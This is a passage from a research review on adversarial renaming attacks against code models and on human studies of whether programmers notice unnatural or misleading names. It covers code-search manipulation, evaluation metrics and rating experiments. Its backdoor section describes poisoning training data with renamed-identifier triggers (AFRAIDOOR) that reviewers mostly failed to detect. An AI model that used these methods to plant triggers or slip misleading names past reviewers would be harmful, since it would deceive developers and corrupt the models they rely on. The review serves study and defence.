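Some constraints restrict a name's form but not its meaning. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, use one in an attack on code search engines, which compare the embedding of a query with the embeddings of stored programs. The attacker renames identifiers in an unrelated program until it ranks high for a chosen query.

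Wang and colleagues give the example of a Python function, `write_fits`, which writes a table to a file, and the query "fastest way to load data". One altered version renames the function `preloadfastrab` and contains a variable called `getToElasticsearchgpu`. They say that long, unintelligible names like these are typical when names are chosen only for their effect on the model, and that both programmers and coding agents would notice them.

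Wang and colleagues require a new name to have at least as many underscores or capital letters as the old one, and they never replace an underscore that separates two words. This preserves the two common ways of writing compound names, `snake_case` and `camelCase`. The rule barely weakened the attack, with the average gain in similarity to the query falling from 0.395 to 0.389 on the model used to craft the names. They conclude that when the best replacement breaks the rule, there is often another that obeys it and works about as well.

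The rule has so little effect that it may not exclude many names. It requires only "at least as many" underscores and capitals as the original name, so `fitsfile`, which has neither, may become `getSingletonWebService`, as it does in one of their altered versions. BeamAttack's `Cooks` and ALERT's `MATRIX` would pass for the same reason. Requiring the same pattern of capitals would have excluded all three.

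Wang and colleagues also add to their objective a term that rewards words resembling those in the query. The term has a weight of 0.1 and works like the penalty in the general formula, except that it raises the score of wanted names instead of lowering the score of unwanted ones. With this term and the style rule, the attack renames `write_fits` to `load_fast`. Two other variables become `wayus` and `dataest`, which fully satisfy the style rule but appear to be made from pieces of "way", "data" and "fastest".

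`load_fast` is the best-formed of these names and also the most deceptive, because the function writes data rather than loading it. ACCENT and ALERT would have kept the new name close to `write_fits`, and so indirectly to what the code does, whereas a style rule does not. None of the constraints compares a new name with the code's behaviour, so if the original name was misleading, a close replacement will be too.

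### Limits on how much changes

An attack can also limit the amount of renaming, whatever the names are. Yefet and colleagues allowed one changed variable, and Zhou and colleagues allowed ACCENT two or three identifiers. Other attacks set no such limit, and researchers measure afterwards how much they changed. Du and colleagues use four measures:

- **Identifier change rate** is the number of renamed identifiers divided by the number of identifiers, with both totals taken over all programs. Yang and colleagues use the same fraction for local variables only and call it the variable change rate.
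- **Token change rate** is the number of changed tokens divided by all tokens in the code, including keywords, operators and brackets.
- **Average code similarity** is the cosine between CodeBERT's embeddings of the original and the altered program, averaged over programs.
- **Average edit distance** counts the single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn the old tokens into the new ones. The reported averages often exceed 100, so they must add up the edits over a whole program.

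Du and colleagues consider code better preserved when the similarity is high and the other three measures are low. These measures behave differently from one another on the function that checks whether a buffer is empty. The function has 17 tokens and one local variable, the parameter `buffer`, which occurs twice. The table compares the two replacements from the literature with an invented one, `butter`.

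| New name for `buffer` | Local variables changed | Tokens changed | Character edits per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `butter` | 1 of 1 | 2 of 17 | 2 |
| `queue` | 1 of 1 | 2 of 17 | 4 |
| `qmp_async_cmd_handler` | 1 of 1 | 2 of 17 | 19 |

The first two measures give the same value for all three names because they count changes regardless of the new name. Edit distance rates the longest name as the worst, but it also rates `butter` as a smaller change than `queue`, and `foundait`, one letter away from `foundit`, as almost no change.

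Average code similarity is the only one of the four that reflects meaning, but it compares whole programs, so a few odd names barely change it. On the dataset that `foundait` and `runNothing` come from, BeamAttack's altered programs had an average similarity of 0.98 to the originals in attacks on CodeBERT. Averaged over all their tests, Du and colleagues report 0.9701 for programs altered to fool CodeGPT, 0.9716 for CodeBERT and 0.9715 for PLBART, another code model. They found the gap between CodeGPT and the others statistically significant and attribute it to CodeGPT being harder to mislead, which forces the search to settle for names further from the originals. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the edit distances (127 for CodeGPT, 113 and 110 for the others), but a similarity difference of 0.0015 doesn't show whether a programmer would notice the changes.

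The similarity score is also biased toward ALERT and BeamAttack. Both attacks select names for a high cosine similarity in CodeBERT's embeddings, and the score is itself a cosine similarity of CodeBERT's embeddings. Some of their advantage over random substitution therefore comes from this overlap. Only ratings by people can show whether any of these scores agrees with human opinion.

The change rates also need care because they seem to include programs where the attack failed, counted as unchanged. On one set of vulnerability data, Du and colleagues report an identifier change rate of 0.05% for ALERT against CodeBERT. If that rate covered only successful attacks, ALERT would have renamed one identifier in 2,000, which is impossible in short functions where every success needs at least one new name. ALERT's success rate there was 0.14%, so nearly all the programs added no changed identifiers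 to the count. An attack that rarely works will score well on change rate when failures are included, and the most successful attacks may look untidy to Du and colleagues partly because they succeed more often.

Counting the variables renamed per successful attack avoids the problem. Zhang, Ma and colleagues did this for six tasks and three victim models. RNNS renamed about 3.6 variables on average, MHM about 5.4 and ALERT about 6. ALERT renamed slightly more than MHM, which places no limit on meaning, perhaps because each of ALERT's milder names has less effect on the model. But ALERT usually changed the length of names least. Although it has no length limit, its new names differed in length from the old ones by less than 1.5 characters on average in 15 of the 18 tests. The average difference was 2.0 to 2.5 characters for RNNS and 3.4 to 6.8 for MHM, depending on the task and model.

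A reader would probably prefer six mild changes to five drastic ones, but counting renamed variables favors the five. A tight limit on renames can even make code less natural, because programmers often name variables as a set. Renaming `rows` and `cols` to `height` and `width` keeps a matching pair, but an attack that can rename only one of them leaves `height` next to `cols`. Similarly, if an attack renames the method `copy` to `create` but doesn't rename the related method `copyOf`, each name is fine by itself, but a reader who sees both will wonder what the difference is.

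## Names programmers choose and how bad names affect readers

Word vectors and language models indicate indirectly what a programmer would plausibly write. Researchers have studied this more directly by asking many people to name the same thing and comparing the answers.

### Two programmers rarely pick the same name

In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 234 people online. About 70% were students of computer science or engineering, and respondents averaged 5.8 years of experience. Each received six short scenarios, such as a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, and suggested names for variables, constants and functions a program might need.

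The wording of a description can influence the names people choose. When an English description called a credit card's rewards "benefits", nearly everyone who read it used that word. Feitelson and colleagues therefore gave other respondents the scenarios in Hebrew, although everyone wrote names in English. Those who read the Hebrew version also used "treat", "gift" and "bonus".

To estimate the chance that two people pick the same name, the study adds up squares:

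```
P = Σ pᵢ²
```

Here pᵢ is the share of respondents who gave name i. For the data structure that represents the maze, 28 of the 35 people who read the Hebrew version gave the same name, and the other seven each gave a different one. That makes P = (28/35)² + 7 × (1/35)² ≈ 64.6%, the highest value in the study. The median across 47 versions of the naming questions was 6.9%.

The other extreme was a constant with the value 2000, the number of shekels a customer must spend to earn one benefit point. In the Hebrew version, 44 people gave it 42 different names, and P was about 2.5%. This overstates the chance of a match because the formula also pairs each person with themselves. P would have been 1/44, or 2.3%, even if all 44 names had been different. Counting only pairs of different people, the chance of a match is about 0.2%.

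Other experiments also found that two people were unlikely to choose the same name. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) replaced key words in the descriptions with emojis and found a median probability of 4.9% over 16 questions. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024), Alpern, Lazer and colleagues tested a situation closer to a renaming attack, where the code already exists. They replaced the variable names in Python programs with single letters and asked people for better ones. One of their two experiments, with 71 participants, used code written for the purpose, and the other used three short functions from GitHub.

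Feitelson and colleagues attribute the variety of names to three choices whose options multiply: which concepts to include, which word to use for each, and how to arrange the words. The credit card scenario also had a constant, 4, for the most benefit points a customer can earn in a month. Sixteen people combined "max" and "benefit", as in `max_benefits`. Thirteen added the period, as in `max_benefits_per_month`. Others chose names like `monthly_treat_limit`. Alpern and colleagues likewise trace part of the variety to concepts that some people include and others leave out.

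So one variable can have dozens of natural names, more than the 30 candidates that many attacks allow. Of the 44 answers for the constant 2000, 40 occurred only once. A standard statistical estimate based on that share gives the next person about a 91% chance of choosing a new name. A list of names collected from people will therefore miss most of the names they might choose.

Some constraints also exclude natural names. For example, the length limit in RNNS rules out replacing `max_benefits` with `max_benefits_per_month`, which is ten characters longer, even though these were the two most popular forms.

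People also disagree about which names are better. In a follow-up experiment, two students independently chose the better name from pairs suggested for the same thing. They agreed in 70% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

### Understood, but not always in the same way

Respondents were much better at understanding names than at predicting them. When Feitelson and colleagues asked what a function called `arrangeFilesByName(files)` does, 98 of 100 people answered that it sorts files. Programmers can therefore rename variables without confusing readers, since a different name can still communicate the same thing.

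But participants often disagreed about the details. For `pay(hours, rate)`, 49 people thought the function calculates a worker's pay and 36 thought it transfers the money. For `resize(factor)` on an image, about 30% specifically expected the image to grow, and three people expected it to shrink. These names would not look strange in a code review, but two reviewers could approve the same call with different ideas of what it does.

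Some names contradict the code. Arnaoudova and colleagues introduced the term "linguistic antipatterns" for recurring conflicts between names, code and documentation. Examples include a `setName` method that returns a value and a `customers` variable that holds a single customer. *IDEAL* (2021), which presents a tool for detecting such conflicts, notes that finding them by hand is tedious and error-prone because a developer has to understand the system as well as read the names.

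Developers tend to disapprove of these names when asked. *Towards a Model to Appraise and Suggest Identifier Names* (2021) reports that a survey by Arnaoudova and colleagues confirmed that linguistic antipatterns are poor practice, and that Fakhoury and colleagues found that they increase the mental effort of reviewing code. Bad names are harder to notice in a review than in a survey, though, because the survey draws attention to them.

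Misleading names also turn up in respected code. For an experiment in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson took six methods from popular Java libraries. They did not select the methods for bad names, and discovered only during the experiment that three had problematic ones. Six hand-picked methods are too few to estimate how common the problem is. In one method, a programmer gave the name `targetSting`, which looks much like BeamAttack's `foundait`, to an integer that helps calculate how much of a text to keep. The name is a typo for `targetString`, and even the correct spelling would be misleading, because the variable holds a number.

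### Misleading names and meaningless names

Avidan and Feitelson hid the names of the six methods and asked nine professional developers at one company to explain what the methods do. For each method, some participants saw the original variable names from the start. The others first saw the letters `a`, `b`, `c` and so on, and the experimenter later revealed the real names in two stages. The table shows how many minutes participants took to reach an answer.

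| Method | Original names from the start | Letters first |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 | 7–19 |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 | 12.5–22 |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 | 15–18 |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10, two of four wrong | 8–12, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | one gave up after 21, one wrong | about the same time, all correct |

The original names helped with the first three methods, where the differences were statistically significant. The people who saw the original names did worse with the last two.

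The method `replaceChars` has two `String` parameters, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. It replaces single characters. Given "an" and "om", it changes every "a" to "o" and every "n" to "m", so "nab" becomes "mob". Three of the four participants who saw these names from the start thought that the method looks for the whole string "an", which would leave "nab" unchanged. One of them corrected the mistake after reading further, but the other two did not. Participants who first saw letters instead of these names did not start with this misunderstanding.

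From this, Avidan and Feitelson conclude that bad names can mislead readers as much as good names inform them. Feitelson and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones. The evidence for this stronger claim is thin, consisting of three wrong answers and one person who gave up, with no statistical test of the errors. The participants who started with letters in place of names also saw the real names before the end, so the experiment partly compares reading the names first with reading the code first.

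Still, the mechanism is plausible and matters for attacks on code that people review. A misleading name that seems to make sense could lead a reviewer to stop reading, while one that is clearly out of place, such as `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in a function about buffers, gives them a reason to read the code itself.

The harm a bad name does also depends on which variable has it. In 79% of cases, participants said the parameters had helped them more than the variables inside the method. Their task was to work out what a whole method does, which may favor parameters, but the result suggests that one bad parameter name can do more harm than several bad loop counters. Measures such as the identifier change rate count all variables equally.

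### Descriptive names and finding defects

Names can make a reviewer's work harder even when they aren't misleading. Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues asked people to describe what code does. Comprehension was best when names were full words, though the advantage over abbreviations was often not statistically significant. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) describes an experiment in which professional C# developers found defects faster when identifiers were words than when they were letters or abbreviations.

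Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, compared two sets of names that would both look normal in a project. In a web experiment, 88 Java developers searched for errors in 27-line programs while seeing only seven lines at a time. One version used short names such as `input` and `result`, and the other used longer names such as `notConverted` and `convertedInput`. Developers found semantic defects, where the code runs but does the wrong thing, about 14% faster with the descriptive names. Only the more experienced developers benefited clearly. The names made no difference for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

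One of the programs converts names from `snake_case` to `camelCase`. Its defect is a call that lowercases the first letter of each word after the first instead of capitalizing it. In the short version, the call is `lowercase(parts[i])`, inside a method called `camelcase`. In the descriptive version, it is `lowercaseFirstLetter(singleWordParts[i])`, inside `convertUnderScoreToCamelCase`. The longer names describe the code's intended behavior more precisely, so the reader has more to check the code against.

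An attacker who wants to hide a flaw could therefore replace descriptive names with vague ones like `input` and `result`. These names are among the most common in programming, so a constraint that favors common names would allow them. However, a 14% difference in time would not stop a patient reviewer, and names matter less in some code than in others. In *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (2021), splitting a complicated expression into steps with meaningful names significantly raised the share of correct answers for only one of six functions, though the share also rose, not significantly, for four others.

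### Do programmers prefer predictable code?

Low cross-entropy is a sensible constraint only if people like code that a language model can predict easily. *Do Programmers Prefer Predictable Expressions in Code?* by Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues tested this with pairs of Java lines that do the same thing. One line in each pair came from a real project, and the other was the same line with the two sides of an operation swapped or with unnecessary parentheses added or removed. For example, 93.5% of participants preferred `message[i * 2 + 2]` to `message[2 + 2 * i]`.

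In the first study, 60 programmers each judged 80 pairs of lines to which a simple language model gave very different predictability scores. They chose the more predictable line 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The second study used a transformer, the type of network behind current large language models, and included pairs with smaller differences in score. Its 59 programmers chose the more predictable line 66.6% of the time, and their preferences grew stronger as the difference in predictability increased.

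So programmers' preferences partly follow predictability, but a third of individual choices still went against the better model. Much of the disagreement with the simpler model concerned parentheses, because people tended to prefer more of them whatever the model predicted.

These studies provide little direct evidence about renaming, because no participant compared different names. Casalnuovo and colleagues considered the harm from bad names well established, and testing it would have meant showing whole functions. However, they shuffled names in their collection of Java code and measured how a language model's average surprisal changed. When variables of the same type exchanged names within a method, it typically rose by about 0.7 bits, so the model assigned the original less than twice the probability. When variables of different types could exchange names, it rose by about 1.7 bits.

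Swapping the names of two integers called `start` and `end` misleads the reader about which is which, even though both have the same type. If such swaps add less than one bit on average, a predictability filter loose enough to accept the variety of names programmers use will probably let many of them through.

Less predictable code also takes slightly longer to understand. In *Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?*, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan asked programmers to work out the results of Java expressions and analyzed results from 111 participants. Correct answers took an estimated 23.3 seconds for the less predictable version of an expression and 21.8 seconds for the more predictable one. There were large exceptions, including an unusual loop that participants worked out 26 seconds faster when it had added parentheses, even though the parentheses made it less predictable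 according to the language model.

### Ordinary names that are wrong

A naturalness constraint has to allow many unusual names, because programmers often choose them. In the `reverse` method that Avidan and Feitelson used, one parameter is named `endIndexExclusive`. The name is long and fairly rare, but it indicates that the method stops just before the given position. All the participants who first saw the code with letters in place of variable names missed this detail until they saw the name, even though the code contained `- 1`.

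Suppose an attacker changes `endIndexExclusive` to `endIndexInclusive`. The new name has the same length and capitalization, differs in only two letters, and probably has an embedding close to the original's. It would satisfy most of the constraints that attacks use, and a programmer could well have written it for another method. In this method it is false, and it could lead a reviewer to overlook an error at the edge of an array.

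To find out whether a name misleads readers, an experimenter should ask them what the code does, as Avidan and Feitelson did, and count the wrong answers. Asking readers whether `endIndexInclusive` looks natural would not show that it is misleading, unless they also checked the name against the code.

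## Studies in which programmers rated adversarial code

Researchers who want to show that an attack's new names are natural usually ask a few programmers to rate them. The programmers see the original code beside the altered version, with the new names highlighted, and give a score from 1 to 5. Other researchers have hidden altered programs among ordinary ones and counted how many of the altered ones people found. A name that does badly in one of these tasks may do well in the other.

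### Rating highlighted names

In their study of ALERT, Yang and colleagues set the design that later studies followed. They compared three attacks on C functions from the FFmpeg and QEMU data: ALERT, the original MHM, and a version of MHM restricted to names from ALERT's lists. They kept functions of at most 200 tokens for which all three attacks had produced successful adversarial examples and had renamed at least one variable in common. This left 196 functions, from which they sampled 100.

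Four programmers from outside the research team rated the new variable names. Each had a computer science degree and at least four years of programming experience. They scored the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), without knowing which attack had produced the name.

ALERT's examples averaged 3.95, and MHM with ALERT's lists scored slightly lower. Unrestricted MHM scored much lower, but Yang and colleagues give two averages for it, 2.18 in the introduction and 1.86 in the results, and don't explain the difference. It is also unclear how many pairs each participant rated. A hundred functions and three attacks make 300 pairs, but they write that each participant evaluated "the 100 pairs".

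The main result still holds. ALERT scored about two points higher than unrestricted MHM on a five-point scale, and all four raters scored it higher. Programmers do find names that CodeBERT suggests for the context more natural than names drawn at random. The two versions of MHM differ only in their candidate names, so the improvement between them must come from ALERT's candidate lists. Four raters are too few, though, to settle whether ALERT's own search produces slightly more natural code than MHM's.

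Tian and colleagues reused the design to evaluate CODA. They altered ten programs for each of 15 combinations of task and model, using CODA, ALERT and CARROT (an earlier attack that also renames identifiers) on each program, which gave 450 pairs. Four raters with at least five years of programming experience judged how well the changes suited the surrounding code and whether the new names kept the original meaning. CODA and ALERT both averaged around 4.50, and CARROT averaged 2.94.

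ALERT scored about half a point higher than in its own study, even though Tian and colleagues used the published version with its recommended settings. The raters were different people, and the programs covered more tasks and languages. The competing attacks also differed, and raters may be more generous to a mediocre name after seeing several absurd ones, or stricter after seeing good ones. An attack that scored 4.5 in one study therefore doesn't necessarily produce more natural names than an attack that scored 4.0 in another.

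In 2026, Duan and colleagues ran a larger study to evaluate Strike, and their results conflict with those of the CODA study. Each of their 12 raters had at least a master's degree in computer science and more than five years of experience, and scored 330 pairs produced by five attacks, including Strike, CODA and ALERT. Strike scored near the top of the scale for naturalness. CODA scored lowest, below even ALERT, which it had tied with in 2023.

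Duan and colleagues suspect that CODA scored low because it inserts blocks of code from other programs, which can upset the structure and indentation. But Tian and colleagues, who developed CODA, write that it borrows only names from other programs and otherwise rewrites the existing loops, branches and calculations. The low score may have another cause, such as the unrelated names that CODA uses when close ones fail to mislead the model.

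None of the raters in the three studies knew which attack they were judging, so they could not deliberately favor one. Even so, each research team's own attack ranked at or near the top. The teams chose the competing attacks, the settings and the programs, and any of these choices can affect the ranking. A comparison by people who had not built any of the attacks would be more convincing.

Strike's score is also weak evidence about names, because the attack renames identifiers last and stops as soon as the model fails. It first inserts lines that do not affect the result, then rewrites control structures and reorders statements. In the example that Duan and colleagues publish, the model failed during the first step, so a rater judging that program's naturalness would have seen a few added lines but no renamed identifiers.

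Of the three teams, only Duan and colleagues report how closely their raters agreed. They got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.679, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, a value between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. Mu (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, warns that manual evaluation may introduce bias and uses GPT-4 to score ALERT's examples instead.

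### What an average of 4 can hide

Yang and colleagues call their 100 functions statistically representative, based on a sample-size calculator. The sample does represent the 196 functions it was drawn from, since it includes more than half of them. It is less clear whether those 196 resemble the code an attacker would want to alter.

Yang and colleagues showed raters only functions on which all three attacks succeeded. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, because an attacker has no use for them, but requiring all three to succeed favors functions on which the model is easy to fool. ALERT may need only one or two mild changes to such a function. Where the model is harder to fool, the attack has to rename more variables or use stranger names, and people would probably rate the result lower. The limit of 200 tokens also keeps the number of variables small, though a reader of a long function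 may pay less attention to any one name.

The average also doesn't show how the scores vary. An average of 4 could mean that raters gave almost every name a 4, or that they gave three quarters of the names a 5 and the rest a 1. The second pattern would be acceptable to someone hiding a single security flaw, who can generate several versions and submit the best one, but someone altering hundreds of functions automatically would leave a quarter of them looking absurd.

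None of the three studies included variables that a programmer had renamed for ordinary reasons, so no one knows what score a good human choice would have received. Programmers often dislike each other's variable names, as the frequent naming suggestions in Microsoft's code reviews show, so ordinary renamings might also average about 4. If they averaged 4.8 instead, ALERT's names would be noticeably worse than the ones people choose.

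*ReCode* (2022) is a benchmark that tests whether models still write correct code after someone alters the prompt. The researchers shuffled together 150 altered and 150 unaltered samples from two collections of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Five people who knew Python then scored the samples as 0 (not natural), 0.5 (possible in practice but rare) or 1 (natural).

The unaltered samples averaged 0.92 in both HumanEval and MBPP, so raters found fault even with the original code. The altered samples averaged 0.75 for HumanEval and 0.80 for MBPP. Because the unaltered HumanEval samples also fell short of a perfect score, the alterations account for only 0.17 of the altered samples' 0.25 shortfall. Simulated typing errors, such as swapped letters and random capitals, caused most of the drop in both collections. The alterations covered descriptions, layout and code structure as well as function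 names, so these averages don't show how raters would judge renamed variables alone.

The word "natural" can describe code that people would accept or code that they would write. In *NatGVD* (2025), which presents an attack on vulnerability detectors, the researchers asked about both. The attack changes code structure but not names, for instance by turning a `while` loop into a `for` loop. Ten people looked at examples of each kind of change. Six had more than ten years of software development experience, and six were experienced security researchers. All ten said the changes were natural and that they would not be surprised to see such code in a project. But four said they would not write two of the changes themselves, although they had seen others do so.

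An attacker only needs a reviewer to accept the code, but the second answer matters more to someone testing a model on everyday code. The unanimous approval is weak evidence for either purpose, because participants saw examples that illustrated the rules rather than a random sample of the attack's output, and they had no unmodified code or competing attack for comparison. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) describes a larger study with developers, intended to establish concrete criteria for naturalness.

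### Two questions in one

The statement that Yang and colleagues gave their raters makes two claims, that the new name looks natural and that it preserves the original meaning. Tian and colleagues also combined the two in a single score. Names can easily satisfy one claim and not the other:

| Old name | New name | Looks natural? | Preserves the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `remove` | `delete` | Yes | Yes |
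| `foundit` | `foundait` | No | Yes, if the reader sees a typo |
| `endIndexExclusive` | `endIndexInclusive` | Yes | No |
| `buffer` | `qmp_async_cmd_handler` | No | No |

A rater who half agrees with the statement might give both `foundait` and `endIndexInclusive` a 3, even though the names pose different risks. A reviewer would probably correct `foundait`, but `endIndexInclusive` could lead the reviewer to approve a bug.

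*ReCode* asked raters about meaning separately from naturalness, using pairs of original and altered samples. The alterations averaged 0.92 for meaning in both collections, while the same kinds of alteration averaged 0.75 and 0.80 for naturalness. If one question had covered both, raters might have given these samples middling scores, which would not have shown that the alterations mostly affected how natural the code looked.

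Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as naturalness scores, on which 5 means "very natural". A low score for MHM could instead reflect names that looked natural but did not keep the original meaning. Both complaints, unnaturalness and changed meaning, are justified for `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. But when the new name is an ordinary one that belongs in some other function, we cannot tell from the score alone which complaint the rater had.

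Duan and colleagues did better by asking about contextual naturalness and similarity separately. Naturalness covered whether the changes looked like a developer's work and suited the context. But similarity also combined two judgments, resemblance to the original code's structure and plausibility to a human reader.

Preserving the original meaning matters less in a new function, because its reviewer never sees the old names. In a highlighted comparison, raters can therefore mark a name down for a difference that nobody would see in practice. They can also favor a close synonym of a misleading old name, because they compare the two names and may not work out what the code does.

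### Searching for unmarked changes

Quiring and colleagues tested plausibility without showing participants the original version of the modified code. The 15 participants were four undergraduates, six graduate students and five professionals. Each received nine solutions to the same Google Code Jam problem, all by different programmers. Three were original and served as references. Participants had to classify each of the other six as original or modified, knowing that three were modified, and briefly explain each choice.

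On average, participants sorted 60% of the files correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Undergraduates scored 66.7%, professionals 60.0% and graduate students 55.6%, but the groups are too small to rank. In several cases, participants mistook the original programmer's unused type definitions or inconsistent use of operators for signs of tampering.

Quiring and colleagues describe 60% as only marginally better than guessing, but the estimate is imprecise. The standard deviation across the 15 participants was 21.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 72%. Participants may have been guessing, or they may have been able to recognize a fair share of the altered files. Reliably distinguishing 60% from 50% would take about 200 independent judgments, and this study had 90. Because the attack changed more than names, the result does not apply to renaming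 alone.

Research on backdoors tests renaming more directly. In a backdoor attack, an attacker slips altered programs with wrong answers into a model's training data. The model learns to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever its input contains a certain signal, called the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. People who check the training data by hand can stop the attack if they recognize the altered programs.

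*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) introduces AFRAIDOOR, which uses renamed identifiers as its trigger. It replaces each local name in a program with the one that most strongly pushes a separate model towards the attacker's answer, so the new names differ from program to program. The attack has no naturalness constraint and checks only that each new name is legal and not already in use.

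Three software engineers with at least four years of Python experience searched three sets of 375 functions for the altered ones. The researchers had explained data poisoning and backdoors to them but had not said what the triggers looked like. Each set used a different trigger. One contained AFRAIDOOR's renamed functions, another contained functions with a fixed piece of dead code (an `if` statement whose condition is never true), and in the third the dead code varied from function to function.

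The engineers found all the functions with fixed dead code and 88.89% of those with varied dead code, but only 4.45% of the renamed ones. One engineer found none of the renamed functions, and the other two found one each. The percentages imply that each set held 15 altered functions. The engineers spent an average of 126 minutes on the renamed set, compared with 44 and 67 on the others.

Each of the two engineers found one altered function, probably by luck. The paper defines the false positive rate as the share of clean functions that a participant wrongly flagged, and reports 95.00% and 95.65% for the two engineers. By that definition, each would have flagged more than 340 clean functions. The numbers make more sense as shares of the functions each engineer flagged, 19 out of 20 and 22 out of 23. Flagging 20 of the 375 functions at random would catch 0.8 of the 15 altered ones on average,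 close to the one that each engineer found.

In interviews afterwards, one engineer reported finding no obvious pattern among the renamed functions and eventually flagging those with messy code. The engineer found the fixed dead code much easier to detect and, after noticing the same exception-handling lines for the third time, used the editor's search function to find the rest. Part of the difference in detection therefore comes from repetition across the set. A reviewer who sees only one of these functions would not see the repetition, though an `if` statement that never runs might look suspicious anyway.

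*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) reports a later experiment that had a very different result for the same attack. The 20 participants had computer science backgrounds. One group of ten knew about backdoors in image recognition, and the other knew about backdoors in language processing. Each participant examined 450 programs, 50 for each of nine triggers, and a majority vote in each group decided which programs counted as flagged. The triggers were AFRAIDOOR, a simpler identifier trigger, dead code, and six changes of coding style, which the paper presents as its own attack.

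| Trigger | Three engineers (2023) | Image-backdoor group (2025) | Language-backdoor group (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFRAIDOOR's renamed identifiers | 4% | 58% | 75% |
| Simpler identifier trigger | not tested | 50% | 67% |
| Dead code | 100% fixed, 89% varied | 92% | 100% |
| Changes of coding style | not tested | 42% | 50% |

The percentages are the shares of altered programs that participants found. The groups did better than chance with AFRAIDOOR. Of the programs they flagged in that set, 54% and 64% were altered, whereas random flagging would give about a quarter.

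The higher share of altered programs may explain part of the contrast with 2023. The later paper reports that 25% of each set, or 10 of 50 programs, carried a trigger, but 10 of 50 is 20%, and the reported detection rates fit 12 of 50. Even so, about one program in four had strange names, compared with one in 25 in the earlier test, which makes a pattern easier to spot. The programs and the participants' background knowledge may have differed too. The group vote also makes the results harder to compare, because it does not show how many altered programs a typical individual found.

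Both experiments asked people to look for tampering, as did the human evaluation in *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), where annotators picked out possibly poisoned snippets from a list. One altered snippet contains the variable `expired_ite`, which could pass for a hurried abbreviation in an unmarked list, although someone rating it in a highlighted pair would have every reason to mark it down.

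### Which task is closer to code review

People may not notice a name on their own even if they rate it poorly when it is pointed out. Raters strongly disliked MHM's random names when Yang and colleagues highlighted them, but the three engineers in 2023 could not find functions whose names an algorithm had also chosen without regard to naturalness. This is not a controlled comparison, because the attacks and programs differed, and the 2025 groups did much better. Still, it suggests that highlighting can make an attack look easier to catch than it is.

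When a reviewer reads a new function, nothing shows which names an attacker changed, so the task is closer to searching unmarked code. Reviewing a patch that renames variables in existing code is more like seeing a highlighted pair. If the attacker Yang and colleagues have in mind submits new code, the reviewer would not face the situation their rating study tests.

The search experiments also differ from code review because participants were told that some of the code had been tampered with. Quiring and colleagues even gave the exact number of modified files. Reviewers normally get no such warning and may go a whole career without meeting an adversarial name, so the experiments probably overestimate what they would notice.

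Their scoring may underestimate how often code review would remove a trigger, however. Participants got credit only for identifying a program as altered, so an engineer who disliked a variable name but took it for ordinary bad style would count as having missed the trigger. In a review, the same reaction might have led to the variable being renamed. Reviewers also know their project's vocabulary, which helps them recognize a name that does not belong.

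None of these studies observed people doing ordinary code review. To test the threat that Yang and colleagues describe, an experimenter could give programmers patches to review without mentioning attacks. Some patches would contain a security flaw and adversarial names, some would contain the same flaw and names that people had chosen, and some would contain no flaw. The experimenter would count how often reviewers asked for a different name and how often they found the flaw. If reviewers missed the flaw more often with the adversarial names, those names would be misleading people as well as the model.

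## Interviews and a survey on what makes a code change natural

The raters in those studies had to decide for themselves what "natural" meant. In *Evaluating Program Repair with Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) first asked developers to define it. They then had other developers judge 1,098 behavior-preserving changes, most of them renamings, and tested seven program repair tools on the altered code. The larger study mentioned above, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, is the revised version of this paper.

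A program repair tool takes code with a known bug and proposes a corrected version. Good collections of real bugs are small, so researchers expand them by rewriting the buggy code without changing what it does. A tool that can fix the original but not the rewritten copy has a weakness. Some rewritten copies look unlike anything a programmer would write, so Le-Cong and colleagues wanted to know how many of these weaknesses would matter in practice.

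### Four interviews and two criteria

Le-Cong and colleagues interviewed four senior developers for about 25 minutes each. All had at least five years of experience, and one had 22. When shown examples of altered code and asked whether the changes were natural, three of the four were unsure what "natural" meant. Earlier raters may have been just as unsure, but their scores from 1 to 5 would not have revealed it.

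The interviews produced 20 themes. Several concern names, such as whether a name has a meaning, suits its context, follows the project's conventions and matches the thing it refers to. Others concern comments, complicated control flow and the use of computing resources. Two of the researchers sorted the themes into four groups and dropped two groups that only one interviewee had mentioned. The remaining two became the definition. A change is unnatural if it does at least one of these things:

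1. It makes the original code harder to read.
2. It breaks the coding convention of the original code.

The interviewers partly prompted the interviewees' agreement by asking each of them to confirm properties that earlier interviewees had named. Still, both criteria are easy to explain, and they separate complaints that a single naturalness score combines.

The definition covers only harm to the existing code. It does not require that a programmer would ever make the change, so a pointless renaming counts as natural if the new name is as readable as the old one and follows the same conventions. It also doesn't directly address readable names that are false, such as `endIndexInclusive` for a position that the method excludes. The researchers filed consistency between a name and its content, one of the 20 themes, under convention. A judge who knew this might reject the false name, but one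 who thinks of conventions as capital letters and underscores would probably accept it.

### What the judges saw

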